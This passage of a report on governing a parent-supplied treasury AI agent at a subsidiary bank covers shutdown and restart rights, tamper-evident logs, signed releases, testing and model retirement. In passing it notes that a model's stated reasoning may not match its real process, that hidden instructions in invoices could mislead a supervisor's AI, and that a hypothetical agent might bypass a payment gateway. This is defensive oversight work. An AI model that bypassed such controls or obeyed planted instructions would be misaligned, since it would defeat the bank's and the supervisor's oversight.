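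Some banks might prefer to keep a second agent in reserve. They would have to use it regularly under an optional Entra policy, still in preview according to EntraDiff, that disables agents after 90 days without activity.

The bank could run a drill to measure how long its shutdown takes. It could run a copy of the agent on dummy accounts at two payments a minute, have an officer order the shutdown, and count the payments that arrive afterwards. If 20 arrive, some part of the shutdown took about ten minutes.

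### Who may restart the agent

Many people should be able to stop the agent, but only a few should be able to restart it, because a mistaken restart brings back the fault, while an unnecessary stop leaves the bank with an evening of manual work.

Entra partly follows this principle. EntraDiff's *Manage Agent Identities End User* (2026) reports that an agent's sponsor can disable it, but only an owner or administrator can enable it again. A sponsor from the parent therefore can't undo a shutdown, but an owner could. Microsoft advises administrators to remove an ordinary application's other owners before deactivating it, because any of them could reactivate it. The bank should check in advance who owns its agents, since a parent employee who owned the treasury agent could restart it minutes after an officer had stopped it.

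Restarting the agent should require the approval of two bank officers, at least one of them without a post at the parent. They should know what caused the fault, have an accurate payment record and be satisfied that the agent's configuration is the one the bank approved. The parent will usually have to help them establish the cause and check the configuration, because it runs the agent and knows its software best. The officers should weigh the parent's explanation as evidence, much as TSB should have done with SABIS's letter. If they are only partly convinced, they can restart the agent with a daily limit of £1m for group companies and no payments to new recipients, and raise the limit after it has worked properly for a week.

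## Logs that the supervisor can read

The officers who restart the invented bank's agent can ask their colleagues what went wrong that evening. A supervisor who asks a year later, after the parent has replaced the agent and the officers have changed jobs, will have to rely on records. The supervisor also can't simply accept the parent's account, because the parent's conduct may be in question.

### What one entry must hold

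To reconstruct a decision, an outsider needs the instruction and its source, the agent's configuration, the proposed action, the rule that the policy engine applied, the approver and the result. The figures that the engine used also belong in the entry, since nobody can check the engine's decision without them. For the refused £40m transfer, the bank's gateway could write:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
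| Number and time | 48,211; 1 December 2026, 6.02pm |
| Agent | Treasury agent, acting for the bank |
| Instruction | Move all cash above £380m to the parent each evening |
| Source | Operator prompt, parent's treasury team (not verified) |
| Configuration | Version 31 |
| Proposed action | Pay £40m to the parent |
| Figures from the bank's ledger | Liquid assets £420m; unsettled payments £0; sent to group companies today £0 |
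| Rule | Floor of £400m, version 4; the payment would leave £380m |
| Approver | None; an officer cannot approve a breach of the floor |
| Result | Refused |

The source of an instruction is the hardest field to fill in. If the parent assembles the prompt, the gateway receives only the tool call, which doesn't show who wrote the instruction. Identity records help only a little. According to Microsoft, when a blueprint creates an agent in a tenant, the tenant's audit log records the blueprint principal as the actor, so the bank would learn that somebody had used the parent's template but not which employee. The parent's treasury system could sign each instruction with a named person's key, and the bank could check the signature. If there is no signature, the log entry should describe the source as unverified.

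The configuration field matters because the same agent can behave differently a week later. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a warning from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, that agents' actions and capabilities can change, especially if they gain new tools or receive new prompts. The FSB's June consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), suggests tracking versions of prompts so that a firm can return to an earlier one. The log entry needs only a version number that points to the full settings (see "Detecting configuration changes that nobody announced").

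The log should also record the rule's version number. If the bank lowered its floor to £370m on Wednesday, an investigator reading the log on Friday without that number might mistake Tuesday's refusal for a fault.

When an officer approves a payment, the log entry should record the officer's name, the figures on the screen, and when the officer opened and decided the request. The FSB suggests investigating reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged. A supervisor could use the two times to find, for example, that an officer approved a £15m payment four seconds after opening the request.

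### Making alterations visible

Anyone who can edit a log can falsify it. A hash chain makes such changes detectable but doesn't prevent them. A hash is a short value that software calculates from a text, and the same text always produces the same value. In a chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from that entry and the previous hash, so changing one entry changes every later hash.

A toy version with three-digit values shows how this works. Each entry gets a code, which is ten times the amount in millions of pounds, plus 1 for a refusal, 2 for a payment on hold or 3 for a completed payment. The new value is the last three digits of 7 × the previous value + the code. If the previous day ended with 218, the evening's three entries give:

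| Entry | Code | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| £40m, refused | 401 | 7 × 218 + 401 = 1,927 | 927 |
| £5m, paid | 53 | 7 × 927 + 53 = 6,542 | 542 |
| £15m, on hold | 152 | 7 × 542 + 152 = 3,946 | 946 |

That night the bank lodges the final value, 946, with someone outside the group.

Suppose an employee later changes the refused £40m to £4m, to make the parent's request look modest. The first code becomes 41, and the correct values become 567, 022 and 306. If the employee leaves the old values in place, the first entry no longer matches its own value. If the employee recalculates all three, the chain is consistent again, but its final value, 306, doesn't match the outside copy, 946.

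The employee could cheat the toy version by also changing the £15m request to £79m, which would bring the value back to 946. Real systems use a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, whose values are 64 characters long, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same value.

The outside copy is essential, because whoever administers the account where the log is stored (see "Separate cloud accounts and credentials") could rebuild the whole chain. The supervisor, an external auditor or a commercial time-stamping service could hold the copy, which reveals nothing about customers. It protects entries only from the moment the bank lodges it. If the bank lodges it at midnight, someone has almost six hours to rewrite the entry from 6.02pm. Lodging a value every hour would cost little more and leave less time for tampering.

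### Events that never reached the log

A chain protects only the entries in it. If the parent's agent pays an invoice through a tool that bypasses the gateway, the payment leaves no entry and the chain still looks intact. A chain also protects false entries, such as an inflated balance, just as it protects true ones.

The bank should therefore compare the log with its payment ledger every day, matching payments by reference number. Suppose the bank starts 1 December with a balance of £420m. The log contains one payment to a group company, for £5m, but the ledger also contains a £3m payment to a sister company. The closing balance is £415m according to the log and £412m according to the ledger, so someone at the bank has to find out how the £3m was paid without being logged.

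| In the log | In the ledger | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The same payment | Normal operation |
| Nothing | Payment | The agent bypassed the gateway, or an employee paid by hand |
| Payment | Nothing | The payment is still in the queue, or staff cancelled it |
| Refusal | Payment | The gateway did not enforce the refusal, or someone paid another way |

The ledger could also have gaps, particularly if a group service company runs it. The bank can check the ledger against statements from the central bank or the outside banks where it has accounts.

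This comparison can't reveal a missing refusal, because a refusal moves no money. The bank could look for one in the parent's record of the agent's tool calls, if the parent provides it. The ledger also doesn't show which customer files the agent read, so the bank needs the document store's access records as well.

The gateway can prevent some gaps in the log by recording each payment before forwarding it, and blocking any payment it can't record. A full disk would then stop the agent's payments until someone fixed it. That is inconvenient, but for transfers to the parent it is probably better than paying without a record.

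### What a model's recorded reasoning is worth

Many models write out reasoning before they act, but this text may not explain the agent's decision, because a model may describe one set of steps while using another. The FSB's draft suggests logging such reasoning to help explain outputs, and recording an agent's reasoning at each point where it decides by itself. But an annex to the same draft describes an insurer that limits its use of a language model partly because of research on this problem.

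*Response to Consultation*, by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), points out this inconsistency. It recommends relying on records that an outsider can verify, such as tool calls and their results, and keeping the model's reasoning only as an unverified explanation. AIUC has a commercial interest because it has its own standard for such controls, but its argument is based on a weakness that the FSB itself acknowledges.

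Reasoning is even less informative when several agents work in sequence. Ramasamy, who responded to the FSB as an individual, notes that each agent's reasoning covers only its own part of the work. If one agent forecasts the bank's deposits too high and another uses that forecast to decide the transfer, the second agent's reasoning does not explain the error.

Suppose the treasury agent wrote that it could ignore the £400m floor because a large deposit was due the next morning. The text is good evidence that the agent produced those words, but weak evidence of why it requested £40m, since the parent's instruction alone could have led to the same request. An investigator could test this by deleting the mention of the deposit from a saved copy of the prompt and running the agent 100 times on dummy accounts. If the agent still requested £40m about as often as it did with the deposit mentioned,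 the deposit was probably not the reason. The test requires the original configuration, including a model version that the provider may have withdrawn.

If an officer read the agent's reasoning before approving a request, the log should contain the exact text the officer saw, because the officer may have relied on it. For example, an officer might approve £15m partly because the agent promised repayment by morning, whether or not that promise reflected the model's actual processing. AIUC warns that storing reasoning can create risks to privacy, security and legal privilege, so the bank should limit who can read the rest of it.

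### How the records reach the supervisor

The supervisor can obtain the log in three ways, and different people can obstruct each one:

| Form of access | How it works | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| On request | The supervisor asks, and the bank extracts the entries | Bank staff, by delaying or selecting; the parent, if it stores the log |
| Standing read-only access | The supervisor signs in whenever it wants | The root administrator, or whoever manages the supervisor's sign-in |
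| Regular delivery | The bank's software sends copies on a schedule | Whoever runs that software, but only for future deliveries |

Supervisors are used to requesting records and have legal powers to do so. Under the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, for example, the PRA and FCA can require information from a licensed firm and from other members of its group. But a request gives the firm warning of what the supervisor is interested in, and a parent abroad may be slow to reply.

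Standing access lets the supervisor read logs without giving warning, but an administrator can withdraw that access in seconds and blame a technical fault. With regular delivery, the supervisor notices a missing file the next morning, and nobody in the group can recall the earlier copies. However, the sender can still filter a file before it leaves, and the supervisor would accumulate a large store of customer data that it has to protect.

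A small bank could combine two of these. It would send the supervisor the chain's latest value every day and a list of requested payments to group companies every month, and the supervisor could ask for anything else. The supervisor could check any entries it received later against the values it already had, so the bank would gain little by delaying. An independent supplier could hold a second copy of the log in case the bank failed to answer. No supervisor seems to have published a scheme for receiving such values from AI agents, so for now the bank might have to send them to its auditor instead.

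### Customers' secrets and the supervisor's

A log of payments contains customers' names, account numbers and sometimes their letters. Data protection law in the EU and UK generally forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary, but deleting an entry would break the chain. The gateway can store personal details separately and put only their hash in the entry, so that the bank can later delete the details without breaking the chain. The gateway should add a secret random number to the details before hashing them, because otherwise someone could hash every possible account number until one matched.

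The parent needs some of the log, such as the refusals and the reasons for them, to repair its agent. It rarely needs customers' names, so the bank could give it a copy without them.

The supervisor's searches can also be sensitive. If the supervisor looks up every payment that one treasurer approved, and the parent's administrators can read the search history, the treasurer may soon hear about it. The parent should therefore have no access to that history, and most bank employees probably shouldn't either. The law sometimes allows the parent to see supervisory information. Under the US Federal Reserve's rules, for instance, a bank may share confidential supervisory information with its affiliates' staff when this is necessary or appropriate for business purposes. But the bank should decide whether to share it. If the parent's agent could read the bank's correspondence, the supervisor's letters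 might end up in the agent's logs and memory on the parent's machines without anyone having decided to share them.

### Whether the supervisor can read it all

At a small bank, a single agent that takes 2,000 actions a day produces 500,000 log entries in 250 working days. At one minute each, reading them would take more than 8,300 hours, or about a year's work for five people. Three requests each evening to pay group companies produce only 750 entries a year, which one person could read in 12.5 hours.

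The supervisor should choose the filter itself, because the bank might leave out something important. The supervisor could also read a random sample. If 1% of entries were faulty, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one. But a sample that size would almost certainly miss a single improper payment among 500,000 entries.

Supervisors may also use AI to read the logs. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) reports that the FCA wants to become an "agentic regulator" that uses AI to enhance its supervision. That could make large logs much more useful, but an attacker could hide instructions to the supervisor's model in text that the logs include from invoices, emails and prompts. Certavixx Technologies' *Response to Consultation*, a vendor's comments on the FSB's draft, says that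 a monitoring system that shares models or data with the system it monitors may not be able to challenge it effectively. For example, if both systems used the same model, both might misread the same invoice.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor its operation. The Act specifies what the logs must contain at a minimum only for remote biometric identification systems. Article 19 requires the provider, and Article 26(6) the deployer, to keep the logs for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Financial institutions must keep them as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

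That qualification matters in a corporate group. The Act defines a deployer as a company that uses an AI system "under its authority". A bank that uses its parent's agent in its own licensed business would normally fit the definition, and the parent would be the provider if it developed the agent and put it into service under its own name. A parent that also runs the agent and decides what it does could arguably be a deployer as well. If the parent, which the bank may need to check, holds every log, the bank has almost nothing to keep under Article 26(6), even if the bank is clearly the deployer.

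The treasury agent would probably not count as high-risk, because the Act's list does not mention treasury work. The list does include assessing people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and safety components in the supply of water, gas or electricity, so a parent that supplied agents for these purposes would be affected. The EU has postponed the duties for such uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

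US rules for broker-dealers are older and more exact. SEC Rule 17a-3 lists the records a broker must make, including a memorandum of each customer order, and Rule 17a-4 requires the broker to keep those memoranda for at least three years. Since amendments in 2022, an electronic system must either prevent anyone from overwriting or erasing records, or keep a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion from which the broker can recreate the original. A hash chain alone would not meet the second standard, because it reveals that someone changed an entry but can't restore the old text.

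Rule 17a-4 also covers records on another company's servers, including an affiliate's. One of its options applies only if the broker has independent access, meaning it can regularly reach the records and give them to the SEC without the other company's intervention. The other company must promise the SEC not to impede access. This is a good standard for any subsidiary whose parent stores its logs. But the rule was not written for AI agents, and a parent's prompt may not be a record the broker must keep.

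In the EU, the access and audit rights under DORA's Article 30 must be unrestricted, so a technology supplier can't use other contracts or its own policies to limit them. If access would affect other customers' rights, however, the parties may agree on another form of assurance. A parent that mixed the bank's records with a sister insurer's could use this exception to offer a summary instead of the log. Keeping each company's records separate would remove the grounds for doing so.

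### Verifying that a control worked

These laws mostly concern keeping and handing over records. Certavixx complains of a related gap in the FSB's draft, whose 12 practices describe what firms should do but not how a firm, its board or its supervisor could verify that a practice had operated. The FSB's *Summary of document history* (2026) lists Certavixx among many respondents to the consultation, which closed on 22 July.

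The complaint is largely justified about supervisors, because the 12 practices do not mention them and the draft does not appear to specify what evidence a supervisor should be able to examine. It is less fair about firms, because the detailed text recommends audit functions independent of developers, audit trails of agents' transactions, access and audit rights in suppliers' contracts, and checks on whether human reviewers are effective. AIUC considers the practices clear enough as principles and asks for examples of the evidence firms should produce. The FSB offers the practices as a menu, not an international standard, which partly explains the lack of detail.

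In its *Response to Consultation*, EthicAI, which assesses how organisations manage AI, likewise reports that organisations attest to more than their evidence supports. All three respondents could gain business if supervisors demanded more evidence, though TSB's experience with SABIS's letter suggests that the problem is real. Certavixx also wants some failings, including the lack of an unalterable audit trail, to be ones that strengths elsewhere cannot offset. That would be reasonable for an agent that makes payments, but excessive for one that drafts minutes.

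The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October 2026. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB strengthened its recommendations on agents, including more intensive human oversight of riskier uses and clear triggers for when an agent must seek approval. The changes CNA lists do not include a way for supervisors to verify that these measures are in place.

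The invented bank could offer its supervisor such a method. Staff would request a test payment of £21m on an evening the supervisor chose. If the bank held £420m that evening, the payment would leave £399m. The payment system would discard the payment if the engine wrongly allowed it. The supervisor could watch the engine refuse the request, find the refusal in the log, and check that the value lodged that night matched the chain containing the refusal.

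## Control over model updates and shared prompts

The supervisor's test payment shows that the bank's engine worked on one evening, but the parent may later replace the model or edit the prompt. The £400m floor would still apply after either change because it is in the bank's own payment system. A limit that exists only in a prompt may stop working, because its effect depends on the model and the surrounding text.

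Suppose the parent supplies its treasury agent to the bank and to a sister insurer and broker, and all three use the same operator prompt, which lists definitions and then each company's rules. The parent then tells all three that it has harmonised the definitions, and "liquid assets" now include money that other group companies must repay on demand. The group treasurer may see nothing odd in this, since cash that the bank lends to its parent is still in the group.

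For the bank, the edit abolishes the floor. If the evening transfer is a loan to the parent, the agent's calculation changes as follows:

- Old definition: £420m − £40m = £380m, which breaches the floor.
- New definition: £380m + £40m owed by the parent = £420m, which does not.

Under the new definition, no loan to the parent could breach the floor, even one of £420m. The prompt still contains the sentence "Liquid assets must never fall below £400m" and the £5m daily limit. But when the agent asks an officer to approve the other £35m, its explanation will list the bank's liquid assets as unchanged at £420m.

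A new model can have a similar effect without any edit. The bank's other rule requires an officer's approval for "payments of more than £5m a day to group companies". The old model may have applied this threshold to the day's total, while the new one applies it to each payment. The new model would then send four payments of £5m without approval before it reached the floor. The wording allows both interpretations, so the model's developer would have no reason to treat the change as a fault.

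The parent announced both changes, so the bank knew about them. The bank also needs the power to refuse such changes and enough evidence to decide whether to do so.

### What a release contains

The bank should approve a prompt and a model together, because a prompt that works with one model may fail with another. The two companies could treat each change as a numbered release containing the agent's complete configuration, which the bank approves or refuses as a whole. If the bank's log lists version 31 as the running configuration, the new definition would be part of version 32.

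The package has to name the exact version of the model. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer asked whether the undated name of a GPT-5 model would keep working after the dated version ended and, if so, which model it would point to. OpenAI has since listed both names with the same end date. If OpenAI had instead pointed the undated name to a newer model, a bank that had approved only that name would have received an untested model without anyone editing the agent.

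Settings belong in the package too. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists three settings for the randomness of a model's output that the company removed from the 21 October 2026 version of its interface. Requests to that version fail if they use any of these settings. A bank that had reduced the randomness to get repeatable answers would have to test the agent again without that setting.

A shared prompt makes releases harder to manage, because the insurer may want the new text while the bank refuses it. Each company needs its own copy of the shared text, which changes only when that company approves a release. If a local rule depends on a definition, that definition should be in the local company's passage, with a statement that it takes precedence at that company. The parent could still improve the rest of the prompt for everybody, preferably trying changes at one company first.

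The parent then loses some of the convenience of a shared prompt. With three subsidiaries, it might have to maintain three versions, and a fix for one might not work for the others. The parent could reasonably limit this work by supporting only the current and previous releases, as long as a subsidiary that rejects both can switch the agent off and work by hand.

### The bank's own tests

To test version 32, the parent installs it in a separate copy of the agent that is connected to dummy accounts. The bank then runs its own test set. The parent's tests are no substitute, because they will mostly check whether the agent does what the parent wants. The bank's set might include:

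- ordinary evenings on which the agent should pay, to reveal a version that refuses too much
- payments that would leave exactly £400m, and others that would leave £399m
- balances that include a debt from the parent or a deposit that hasn't arrived
- mistakes that earlier versions made.

The test cases in which the parent owes the bank money are essential. If no test included a debt to the bank from a group company, the old and new definitions would give the same answers, and version 32 would pass every case.

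The bank should keep some cases secret from the parent, because the parent's developers might otherwise adjust the prompt until it passed those particular cases. It should also store the test set outside the model provider's tools. OpenAI scheduled its testing service, Evals, to shut down on 30 November 2026, along with a feature that let customers store reusable prompts with the company.

The number of cases depends on how small a deterioration the bank wants to detect. Suppose the old version makes a mistake in 1% of cases and the bank wants to know whether the new one makes mistakes in 3%. Over 250 working evenings, that is the difference between two or three mistakes a year and seven or eight. With the usual two-sided 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of cases for each version is approximately:

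(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.97) ÷ (0.03 − 0.01)² = 7.84 × 0.039 ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 764

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. A slightly more exact formula gives 768, so the bank needs about 770 cases for each version, or 1,540 runs in all. If the rate has tripled, the bank can expect around eight mistakes from the old version and 23 from the new one.

| Old mistake rate | New mistake rate | Cases needed for each version |
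|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | About 770 |
| 1% | 2% | About 2,300 |
| 1% | 1.5% | More than 7,700 |

A bank that only cares whether the new version is worse could use a one-sided test, which needs about 600 cases. Whichever test it uses, the cases must differ from one another, because running 77 situations ten times each would mostly measure how consistently the agent handles those 77.

This testing takes little work for the treasury agent, because software can check whether each payment was correct, but a person has to read an insurer's claims letters. At three minutes a letter, 1,540 letters would take 77 hours, or half that if the insurer had kept its results for the old version. An insurer could hardly do this for a prompt that changes every week, which is a good reason to combine small edits into a monthly release.

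An 80% chance of detection means that the bank would miss a tripled mistake rate one time in five. Smaller increases are harder to detect, and they accumulate. Three successive releases that each raised the rate by half would take it from 1% to about 3.4%, and a test with 770 cases would probably pass each of them. The bank should therefore compare every release with the version it first approved as well as with the previous one, and set a maximum mistake rate for all releases.

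### Two signatures and a way back

Once the tests are finished, the release needs the approval of both companies:

1. The parent signs version 32 and sends it to the bank with a list of the changes.
2. A bank officer who holds no post at the parent reads the list and the test results, and signs or refuses.
3. The bank's software checks that both signatures match the package, and only then starts to use it.
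4. For the first week, the bank sets a lower daily limit for group payments, such as £1m, and keeps version 31 ready.

Each signature covers a hash of the whole package, so changing even one word after the tests invalidates the signatures. The parent's signature matters as well as the bank's because, without it, the bank could alter instructions that the parent has good reason to give, such as its anti-money-laundering rules, or keep running a version that the parent knows to be unsafe.

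The check in the third step works only if the bank's software, not the parent's, assembles the prompt and calls the model. Even without that check, the bank has some control over an announced change because it knows the date. It can stop issuing tokens to the agent when version 32 is due to start, and resume once the parent has restored version 31 or the bank has approved version 32. The bank would still have to find out which version was running (see "Detecting configuration changes that nobody announced").

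If the companies can't agree, the agent should keep running version 31. If a release took effect unless the bank objected in time, the parent would benefit from sending long releases at short notice.

Going back to version 31 means restoring the whole package, because the old model may not work properly with a prompt that the parent rewrote for the new one. The agent's memory may also have changed. Under version 32, the agent might have saved a note that money owed by the parent counts as liquid, and version 31 would read that note the next evening. The bank should save a copy of the memory before each release and, if it rolls back, restore that copy after adding any newer facts the agent still needs.

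### Updates outside the release settings

A subsidiary can control releases well and still miss a change that arrives another way. This happened to customers of CrowdStrike, a security company whose software, called a sensor, monitors computers for attacks.

According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), customers had complete control over new versions of its sensor and could keep chosen computers one or two versions behind. These settings did not apply to Rapid Response Content, which the sensor uses to detect new threats, and which CrowdStrike classed as configuration data, not code. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a Rapid Response Content update to Windows computers, and those that loaded it crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global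 Outage* (2024) reports that the incident affected 8.5 million devices and was still disrupting airlines, banks and hospitals after CrowdStrike had published its review.

The fault had escaped several rounds of tests. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one part of the software expected 21 values while another supplied only 20. In every test, and in the first updates to customers, the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. The July update was the first to require a particular value in that field, and Windows crashed when the sensor tried to read a value that didn't exist. The bank would make the same kind of mistake if it tested version 32 only with balances that contained no debt from the parent.

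CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for this content and let customers choose when and where to install it. The case shows that a customer with control over versions controls only the changes that the supplier counts as a new version. If the bank's agreement covered only "software releases", the parent could class the definitions, the list of group companies or the tool descriptions as data and change them outside the agreement. The agreement should cover anything that can alter what the agent does, whatever the parent calls it.

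The CrowdStrike case is less useful for understanding corporate groups. CrowdStrike and its customers were separate companies, and both wanted the computers to work. The update failed because of a programming error, and CrowdStrike gained nothing from it. The incident is therefore not evidence of how a parent behaves when it wants its subsidiary to do something the subsidiary should refuse. It also did not involve an agent that misread a policy.

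xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had trouble with a prompt. In the early hours of 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of its chatbot Grok on the social network X. Grok then began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* gives examples that include questions about a baseball player's salary and the name of a streaming service. xAI's statement, which IT-Online quotes at length, describes the edit as an unauthorised change that told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but in its own account the change circumvented it. The company promised to publish its prompts, to add checks so that employees could not edit them without review, and to have staff watch for bad answers around the clock.

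heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out that xAI's statement did not explain how one person had such access or why nobody noticed at first. Engadget adds that xAI had also blamed an employee's unapproved edit for an incident that February.

The promised checks covered edits to the prompt, but xAI traced the next failure to an update to other code. According to the company's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update on 7 July 2025 led Grok to post antisemitic replies. xAI blamed text that had reached Grok's prompt. The programmer Simon Willison looked for one of the blamed sentences in xAI's published prompt history, which the company updated by hand, and could not find it.

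The May incident is good evidence for a corporate group that one edit to a shared prompt changes the agent's behaviour for everyone at once, and that a rule requiring review is weak if an employee can save the edit without it. A second signature that the software checks would have made the edit harder. But Grok belonged to a single company, and whoever edited its prompt broke that company's policy, whereas the treasury employee who redefines "liquid assets" may be following the parent's policy. The parent's review would then approve the edit, and only a reviewer at the bank would have reason to stop it. Grok's answers were also public, so users noticed the fault within hours, while nobody outside the group sees a treasury agent's payments.

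### Urgent changes that may only tighten

Joint release takes days, which is too long if an attacker is already using a flaw in the agent's software. The companies could extend their rule for payment limits and let the parent make any urgent change without the bank's signature, provided the change only tightens the restrictions on the agent. Like the parent's emergency limits, the change would expire unless a bank officer confirmed it.

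The rule sounds simple, but it gives good results for only some of the changes a parent might call urgent:

| Urgent change | Is it tighter? | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the cap on group payments from £5m to £2m | Yes, and software can confirm it | Takes effect at once |
| Switch off a faulty invoice tool | Yes | Takes effect at once, and staff pay invoices by hand |
| Add "pay only recipients on the group's list" to the prompt | Unclear, because the model may treat the list as permission to pay anyone on it | Waits for the bank |
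| Install a model that better resists a new kind of attack | Nobody knows before testing it | Waits for the bank |
| Switch off an agent that screens payments for fraud | It restricts the agent but lets more fraud through | Waits for the bank |
| Send new data that helps the agent to recognise attacks | It appears to be | Could take effect at once and stop the agent |

The new data is like CrowdStrike's update, which was meant only to gather information about possible new attacks. That update gave nobody any new permission, so the parent could truthfully have described a similar change as tighter, and the bank's computers would still have crashed. A rule against loosening prevents excessive payments but not a failure that stops everything.

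The rule therefore works best if it covers only a short list of switches that the bank has built and tested in advance, such as lowering a cap, blocking a recipient, turning off a tool or stopping the agent. The parent could operate any of these at 3am but could not send new text, data or software through them. For example, it would block new recipients in the policy engine rather than add a sentence about approved recipients to the prompt. The bank should judge each switch by its effect on the business rather than on the agent, so the list should not include a switch that stops an agent from screening for fraud. The companies would still need the narrow exception to patch such an agent.

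If a repair needs new software or a new model, the agent may have to stay off until the bank has tested it. A short test would let the agent restart sooner, but it is weak evidence. A version that makes mistakes in 3% of cases has about a 19% chance of making no more than one mistake in a 100-case test, so it could easily look as good as a version with a 1% rate. The bank could accept the short test and restart the agent with a limit of £1m a day while it runs the remaining 670 cases. That seems sensible for payments, where a daily limit can contain the damage. An insurer can't set a similar limit on how unfairly its agent words a letter, but it could have staff read every letter until the full test is finished.

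### When the provider retires the old model

The bank can refuse version 32 only while the model in version 31 is available. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic notified developers that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027 and recommended Claude Opus 5.5 as the replacement. After the retirement date, requests to Opus 4.5 on Anthropic's own platforms fail. The 60 days' notice is the minimum that Anthropic promises for publicly released models.

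Suppose the treasury agent uses Opus 4.5 through Anthropic's own interface. Anthropic emails the parent, because the parent is the customer with the active deployment. If the parent needs 20 of the 60 days to prepare a new release, the bank has 40 days left, including Christmas. If testing takes 15 days and reveals a fault, the two companies have 25 days to repair the prompt and test again.

The bank has even less time than that, because it may need to go back to version 31 after switching. If it switches to the new model on 15 January and discovers a serious fault ten days later, version 31 will no longer work. To be able to go back for a month after switching, it would have to switch by 22 December. The bank should therefore ask for a contractual right to receive retirement notices when the parent does, and check the provider's public list itself.

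Notice periods for retiring models vary widely. OpenAI gives at least six months for its main models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster schedule. For example, it announced on 11 June 2026 that GPT-5 would shut down on 11 December. Preview models may get as little as two weeks, so they are a poor choice for handling a bank's payments. An intermediary between the provider and the customer can also end access earlier. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* set 1 May as the end date for Claude Opus 4 on its data platform, while Anthropic's own date was 15 June. A parent that supplies an agent is also an intermediary, and it could drop a model long before the provider does.

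Starting early also has a drawback, because the recommended replacement may change. A reply in *Clarification needed* gives GPT-5.5 as the replacement for GPT-5, but OpenAI now recommends GPT-6.1 Sol. A bank that had promptly tested GPT-5.5 could probably still use it, but would face the next retirement sooner than if it had waited.

The bank has a few ways to gain more time. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. The group could run an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters, on its own machines for as long as it liked, but would have to maintain the system itself. The bank could also approve a second model from another provider in advance, but would then have to test every release twice. None of these options preserves the old agent forever at a reasonable cost. The bank can still keep the rule that an unapproved version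 never starts by default. If the companies still disagree on 22 January, the agent stops and staff move the cash by hand.

### US guidance on supplied models

US bank supervisors have published guidance on testing models since 2011, and much of it resembles the release process described here. On 17 April 2026, they replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance, which it calls SR 26-2, jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

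The guidance applies the principles of model risk management to models from vendors and other third parties, even if the supplier withholds its code, data or methods. Sound practice is for the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance, have its own staff or an outside party validate the model, and monitor whether it remains accurate and fit for purpose. If the supplier has customised the model for the bank, the bank should document and evaluate the adjustments. The section on third-party models does not discuss a parent that supplies a model to its own subsidiary.

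The agencies also want "effective challenge" from people with enough expertise, independence and standing in the organisation to bring about changes. A specialist at the invented bank who may comment on version 32 but can't block it lacks that standing. The agencies accept that a bank may have an urgent business need to use a model before it has finished validating it. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected, and consider controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. A temporary cap of £1m a day would be one such limit.

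However, a footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI models as "novel and rapidly evolving". It adds only that a bank's own risk management should guide its choice of controls for tools the guidance does not cover. The definition of a model also excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, so the guidance probably would not cover the bank's policy engine either. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), Bulletin 2026-13, repeats the exclusion of generative and agentic AI and announces a plan to request information about banks' use of these systems.

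Even for models the guidance covers, the agencies will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, though they may act against unsafe practices or breaches of law that result from poor model management. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30bn in assets.

In October, a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), said the three agencies were asking banks what limits they place on agents, how they approve and audit agents' actions, and how they can shut them down. On 4 November, the OCC (2026) published a framework for its examiners on what it calls "Super Intelligence", which includes generative and agentic AI. The framework has separate parts on model risk, suppliers and testing. It creates no new requirements or supervisory expectations, according to National Law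 Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026). According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the OCC regards the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic systems than the April principles, which apply to other models.

Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) predicts that examiners will look more closely at higher-consequence uses such as payment agents, and reports that they may consider how far a bank relies on a third party's model. The OCC gives the example that a simple agent authorized to start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. If a US bank used the invented bank's treasury agent, an examiner taking this approach would have good reason to ask for the test results and both signatures for version 32,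 although neither document requires the bank to have them.

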